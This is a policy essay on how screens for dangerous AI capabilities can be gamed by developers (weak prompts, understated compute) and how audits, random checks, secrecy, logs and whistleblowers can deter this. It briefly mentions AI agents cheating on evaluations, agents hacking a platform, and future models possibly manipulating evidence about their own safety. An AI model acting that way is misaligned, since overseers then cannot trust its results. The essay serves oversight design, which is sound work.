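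The drawback of using the highest score is that random error pushes it up. Suppose a model's true scores on three benchmarks are all one standard error below their triggers. If the errors are independent, at least one measured score will reach its trigger about 40% of the time, against 16% for a single benchmark. A tester can avoid some of these false alarms by averaging several runs of each benchmark and then using the highest average. This is safe only if the tester includes every run.

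### Why the criteria should differ in kind

Two benchmarks may be less independent than they look. Suppose a model is three points over the trigger on each, and lowering either score costs $0.4 million a point. Lowering both separately would cost $2.4 million, more than the $2 million the developer would save. But weak prompts may lower both scores at once for $1.2 million, which would make gaming profitable. Ten benchmarks that use the same prompts would offer little more protection against this than one.

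Weak prompts don't change training compute, so a developer has to hide that another way, such as by leaving a teacher model out of the total. Neither method delays an assessment that a rule requires every six months. Experts who can demand an assessment whenever something worries them are even harder to plan for, because the developer can't know in advance what they will notice. To get past all of these criteria, a developer has to distort several unrelated things, and each distortion costs money and may leave evidence.

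Different kinds of criteria can partly make up for one another because their weaknesses differ. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold may leave out smaller models with harmful abilities. A time limit does not separate dangerous models from harmless ones, but it limits how long a miss can last. Experts can respond to evidence that no benchmark covers, but outsiders can't easily check their judgement, and experts who work for the developer may feel pressure to stay quiet.

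Criteria for particular dangers miss any danger that nobody has listed. If one dangerous model in ten is dangerous in a way the criteria don't measure, even perfect criteria will flag only 90% of dangerous models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' policies all cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. A policy can therefore omit one of the three, as Anthropic's did when it had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview.

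Even a listed danger may have no usable trigger. The August 2025 version of METR's example framework names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, but leaves developers to define what level is unacceptable. General criteria such as compute, elapsed time and expert concern are more useful for such dangers because they don't require a test for a particular ability. Some developers also study how people use their released models and consult specialists in other fields, which could reveal a danger that needs its own criterion.

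### When a cautious screen flags almost everything

Margins and extra criteria both add false alarms. With ten independent criteria that each flag 10% of harmless cases, 65% of harmless cases need a full assessment, so the screen saves little work.

Too many cases can also damage the full assessment. With two independent screens, the system catches 91% of dangerous cases only if assessors keep recognising 95% of those they receive. If the extra work made them hurry and they recognised only 70%, the total would fall to 67%, less than with one screen. The second screen is worth having only if assessors still recognise at least 79%. Long queues would also give developers more reason to game the screen, because avoiding the full assessment would be more valuable to them.

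Europe may soon have this problem. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. They warned in the European Commission document that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, since hundreds of models were estimated to exceed it within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, using measures other than compute, or giving developers a quick way to contest their classification. Quick challenges would spare harmless models, but they would also give every developer another chance to make its model sound less risky.

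False alarms may still be worth the money. JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of a mistake. To use invented figures, if a full assessment costs $2 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm whenever a model is dangerous, it is worth the money at any chance of danger above 0.2%. Even a screen whose alarms are nearly all false could then be worth using. This answers the objection about cost, but it doesn't help if there are too few qualified assessors.

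An intermediate step would reduce their work. ILAC describes a rule with four results (pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail) instead of the usual two. An AI developer could similarly give models inside the margin a second, moderately expensive test and send them to full assessment only if doubts remain. The second test should use stronger elicitation than the first. If it only repeated the first, models that had narrowly failed would get another chance to pass by luck, as New York students did when teachers re-marked only the papers just short of a pass.

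A developer that releases only a few major models a year could also skip the screen for them and assess each one fully. The European Code already calls for a full assessment before release, and developers can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply to reduce the work. The screen would then matter mainly for updates, fine-tuned versions and models still in development, which are too numerous to assess fully.

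## What do audits, random checks and secrecy add?

Some dangerous cases will pass the screen however carefully a designer sets the triggers, and normally nobody looks at them again. With random checks, assessors give the full assessment to a random sample of the cases that passed. This makes gaming riskier for developers and lets the people who run the screen estimate how many dangerous cases it misses.

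### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer gains B by getting a case under the trigger. If checkers catch a gamed case with probability p, and being caught costs the developer F, gaming stops paying when

p × F > B

F includes any fine, lost sales, damage to the developer's reputation and the cost of the full assessment it then has to undergo. In the earlier example, avoiding the assessment was worth $2 million. If assessors check one in five of the cases that pass, and recognise the gaming in half of the gamed cases they check, p is 10% and F has to be more than $20 million. Checking every case with the same skill would lower that figure to $4 million.

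A smaller penalty still narrows the window. If F is $10 million and p is 10%, the expected penalty is $1 million, which leaves the developer only $1 million of its gain to spend on lowering the score. At $0.4 million a point, the window shrinks from five points to two and a half. A designer who adds random checks can therefore use a smaller safety margin.

Fines alone may be too low to deter gaming. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Adding the $2 million assessment the developer tried to avoid makes F $3 million, so checkers would have to catch more than two out of three gamed cases. A large developer may well fear bad publicity or a delayed launch more than the fine, but both are hard to quantify.

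Gaming is also harder to recognise than danger. If a check finds that a dangerous model passed screening, the cause could be gaming, an honest error or bad luck. A regulator will punish some honest developers if it punishes every miss, but it will rarely punish anyone if it waits for proof of intent. It could instead penalise conduct it can prove from records, such as leaving test runs out of a report.

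### What a clean set of checks can show

If 20 randomly chosen cases all turn out to be harmless, dangerous ones could still make up about 14% of the cases that passed. At a true rate of 14%, 20 clean checks in a row would happen about 5% of the time. When assessors find no misses in n checks from a large pool, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

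| Checks, none of which finds a miss | Dangerous share of passed cases could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These limits assume that the full assessment recognises every dangerous case it receives. If it doesn't, they are too low.

The dangerous cases that pass can also be a small share of the passed cases but a large share of all the dangerous ones. In the first worked example, the screen passed 74 of 100 cases, and 2 of those 74 were dangerous, which is under 3% of the passed cases but a fifth of all the dangerous ones. An assessor who checked 20 of the 74 at random would miss both about 53% of the time.

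Assessors can use a limited number of checks better by concentrating them on scores near the trigger. They might check half of the cases just below it and a tenth of the rest, then count each miss in the first group as two and each miss in the second as ten to estimate the total. They shouldn't stop checking the second group, because weak elicitation or a mild description can put a case far below the trigger.

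A developer with only a few major models a year can't learn much from sampling. Suppose three of its models pass the screen each year, and each has a 10% chance of being checked. Assessors would check none of them in 73% of years and would take about 67 years to complete 20 checks. Even if they checked all three every year, reaching 20 would take nearly seven years, and both the models and the tests would have changed by then.

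For such a developer, fully assessing every major model is probably the better rule. Three assessments a year at $2 million each cost $6 million, and the developer gains nothing by scoring just under the trigger. Random checks are better suited to updates and fine-tuned versions. If there are 200 of these a year, a 10% sample provides 20 checks. A regulator could also pool checks across several developers, although the average might hide one careless company.

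### Auditors chosen and paid by the factory

Someone who carries out random checks but depends on the developer for income may not want to find anything. The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

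Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. They could lose their certification for filing a false report.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

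The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of an honest audit.
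- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20% rate but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat visits to a sample of plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

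The regulator's limit for particles in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the colleges' repeat readings did. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it.

The repeat readings showed no bunching, which ruled out two explanations that did not involve auditors lying. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set a limit that most of them could narrowly meet. Either would have produced bunching in the repeat readings too.

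| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% of readings | 5% of readings |

The last row gives the gap between the compliance auditors reported and the compliance the colleges found. The reform reduced this gap by 81%, though the particle readings still clustered under the limit more than they should have.

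Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the reformed plants. These firms reported more honestly when they had less reason to please the plant, so the improvement can't be explained by better auditors joining the new scheme.

The reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The improvement was also concentrated among the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

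The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for exceeding a limit by less than half, but did so in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, so mainly the worst polluters had reason to fear an honest report. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the average reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

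Because the researchers introduced the reform as a package, they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had its own effect. They argue that higher pay without checks would have done little, since auditors could have taken the money and reported as before. They also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. Two years may also be too short to reveal later problems, such as collusion between auditors and the colleges that checked them.

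Copying the reform in AI would be harder. A college can put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later, but a second AI evaluator needs the right version of the model, the same tools and a lot of computing time. There are also few qualified evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes a lot of work, as it probably does with AI developers. A levy on developers could provide the central fund.

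Even after the audits were reformed, a plant could avoid one altogether by understating its wastewater, however honest the auditors were. Whether a plant needed an audit depended on what it made, how much wastewater it produced and where that wastewater went. For some dye makers, for example, the requirement began at roughly 25,000 litres a day.

### Whether AI auditors see the models that passed

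Most outside evaluators of AI work under a system closer to Gujarat's old one than its new one, because they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan identified these contracts as a possible conflict of interest.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, describes METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of model output, on credits that OpenAI paid for. The company under investigation was therefore covering a large part of the cost, though this doesn't show that METR softened its findings.

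According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators also tend to get limited access to models, limited information and little time. Europe's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

The value of outside review of a screen also depends on which models the evaluators see. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) explains that companies' internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and that outsiders can support either step. An outsider who reviews only the safeguards may never see a model that seemed too weak in the capability assessment to need them.

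Brundage and colleagues propose a much broader audit that would cover a whole company, including models it uses only internally. Auditors could examine training processes and records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. They could then compile their own list of models and look for any that the company had screened out or never screened.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about particular systems. At the second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more private information and a view of the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet. For now, even a good audit might miss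 a model that a company was determined to hide.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and setting waiting periods for people who move between companies and audit firms. They also recommend creating a separate body to audit the auditors and urgently looking for other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat experiment supports several of these ideas. It also suggests adding repeat measurements, because an auditor without financial ties can still be careless.

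Anthropic's current policy goes some way towards this. The company promises to choose reviewers who have no financial interest in it and don't get all their revenue from it and similar firms. These reviewers would receive a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and could publish their disagreements. But Anthropic largely decides which internal models the report covers, so a reviewer who sees only the report can't tell whether the company was right to leave a model out.

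NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary White House document that included a more general pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An auditor hired under this pledge could check NVIDIA's preliminary scores as well as its detailed assessments, but only if the contract covered them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

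### What happens after an auditor finds something

An audit deters gaming only if a bad finding has consequences. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the paper's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the finding.

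Companies may fix problems quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so 86% is better read as an upper limit on how often they did nothing. Governments' responses were also weak. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

In the deterrence condition, F may be close to zero for many findings, in which case even frequent checks would deter very little. A better rule would require the company to answer each serious finding by a set date and the auditor to test the fix.

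Once a company releases a model, outside evaluators can test it whether or not the company's own screen flagged it, so they can find cases the screen missed. Public release doesn't help them check models that a company uses only internally.

### What the new state laws add

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The bill would have delayed the requirement to give the small AI audit industry time to grow, but the law as passed omits it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without strong outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

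Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. They describe a division of labour in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check the claims. They consider the law a critical first step, but conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. They also list which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the results. This choice is itself a screen, and a verifier who looks only at covered companies won't find one that escaped coverage by understating its compute or revenue.

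In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The state is to certify verifiers under SB 813 by 2028, according to Stan.

These laws deal mainly with who may audit and to what standard. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the governor also asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether to define an adequate audit. An evaluator inside a company could see models that never reach a full assessment, while an auditor who comes only for the annual audit would have to ask for them.

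Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with California's and New York's laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Incident reports can expose a dangerous model that passed a screen, but only after something has gone wrong.

Any of these audits would be more useful for checking screens if the developer kept a complete list of the models and updates it had screened, including those that passed, and the auditor chose some at random to examine. The auditor would also compare the list with records of computing use, in case the developer had left something off.

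### Secret triggers and secret tests

A developer that doesn't know where the trigger is can't aim just below it. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 60, and a regulator secretly sets the trigger somewhere between 40 and 60, with every point equally likely. Lowering a score by one point within that range reduces the chance of a full assessment by 5 percentage points. If avoiding the assessment is worth $2 million, each one-point reduction saves the developer an expected $0.1 million but costs $0.4 million, so gaming the screen loses money.

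The calculation depends on distortion taking substantial resources. If a developer can lower a score by 20 points with almost none, it will do so wherever the trigger is. Secrecy also weakens with use, because a developer whose model scores 52 and passes learns that the trigger is above 52. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose a new trigger each time.

In 2026, the US government discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models, but didn't plan to publish the details. It asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor. Safety advocates criticised the secrecy, and Semafor's columnist pointed out that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods. He thought the government had little to hide yet because the science was so immature, but that it might reasonably keep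 knowledge about cyber attack and defence secret.

The government has good reason to keep some of the testing secret, because published test questions can end up in a model's training data and a detailed cyber test may help an attacker. But if everything is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government tested a model properly, applied the same standard to every company or ignored a bad result. People who spoke to Politico said the testing would exempt lower-cost software. If the government doesn't explain how it decides which models are exempt, outsiders can't check whether a company described its product in a way that avoided the test.

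Keeping a threshold secret from outsiders weakens accountability without preventing gaming, because the developer, which is the party that could game the threshold, still knows it. Microsoft publishes no score for its trigger, and Google DeepMind published none for its alert threshold, so only the developer knows the number, if there is one.

The Gujarat scheme suggests a better division between what to publish and what to keep secret. Everyone knew the rules and the 20% rate of repeat visits, but auditors didn't know which readings the colleges would check. An AI regulator could similarly publish what it tests for, which models it covers and how it decides, while keeping the exact questions and the choice of random checks secret until afterwards. It could also give an independent body a sealed copy of the questions and scoring rules before testing, so that someone could later confirm that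 nobody had changed them.

### Records and the people who keep them

A checker can recognise gaming much more easily if the developer writes down its test plan beforehand. The plan should name the model version and fix the prompts, tools, time limits, number of runs and trigger. It should also say how testers will count refusals and cheating, since METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. If testers have a good reason to depart from the plan, they can record the change and the reason, and report the result under both the original and the revised plan.

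The computer that runs the tests should log every run automatically. If testers write the log themselves, they can leave out the runs that went badly.

Published reports do not replace such logs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the *STREAM* standard. Although these were among the most detailed reports available, each included useful details that the others left out.

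Under one of its policies, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. This could catch missing test runs, which few people would have time to look for. But Anthropic warns in the same policy that future models might be able to manipulate evidence about their own safety, so someone should keep a copy of the logs that the models can't alter.

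The person who scores the test should not benefit from a low score. A company can give the job to a team that doesn't answer to the people launching the product and whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. This is weaker than using outsiders, because the scorers may still sympathise with their colleagues, as New York's teachers did with their students. But it is much cheaper, and a company can do it for every small update.

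Employees may know about gaming that no outside auditor would find. SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Anthropic also lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them more than one person to report to, and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. It shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice an omission.

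Whistleblowers increase p in the deterrence condition. If 20 people know that a score was gamed and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 33%. For a benefit of $2 million, the penalty then has to exceed about $6 million, compared with $20 million when p is 10%. But colleagues influence each other, so the chance could be much lower in a company where people are afraid to speak. They also have to recognise that something is wrong, and a tester who has always used simple prompts may not. Someone who knows that a report leaves out nine of ten test runs can give an investigator specific evidence.
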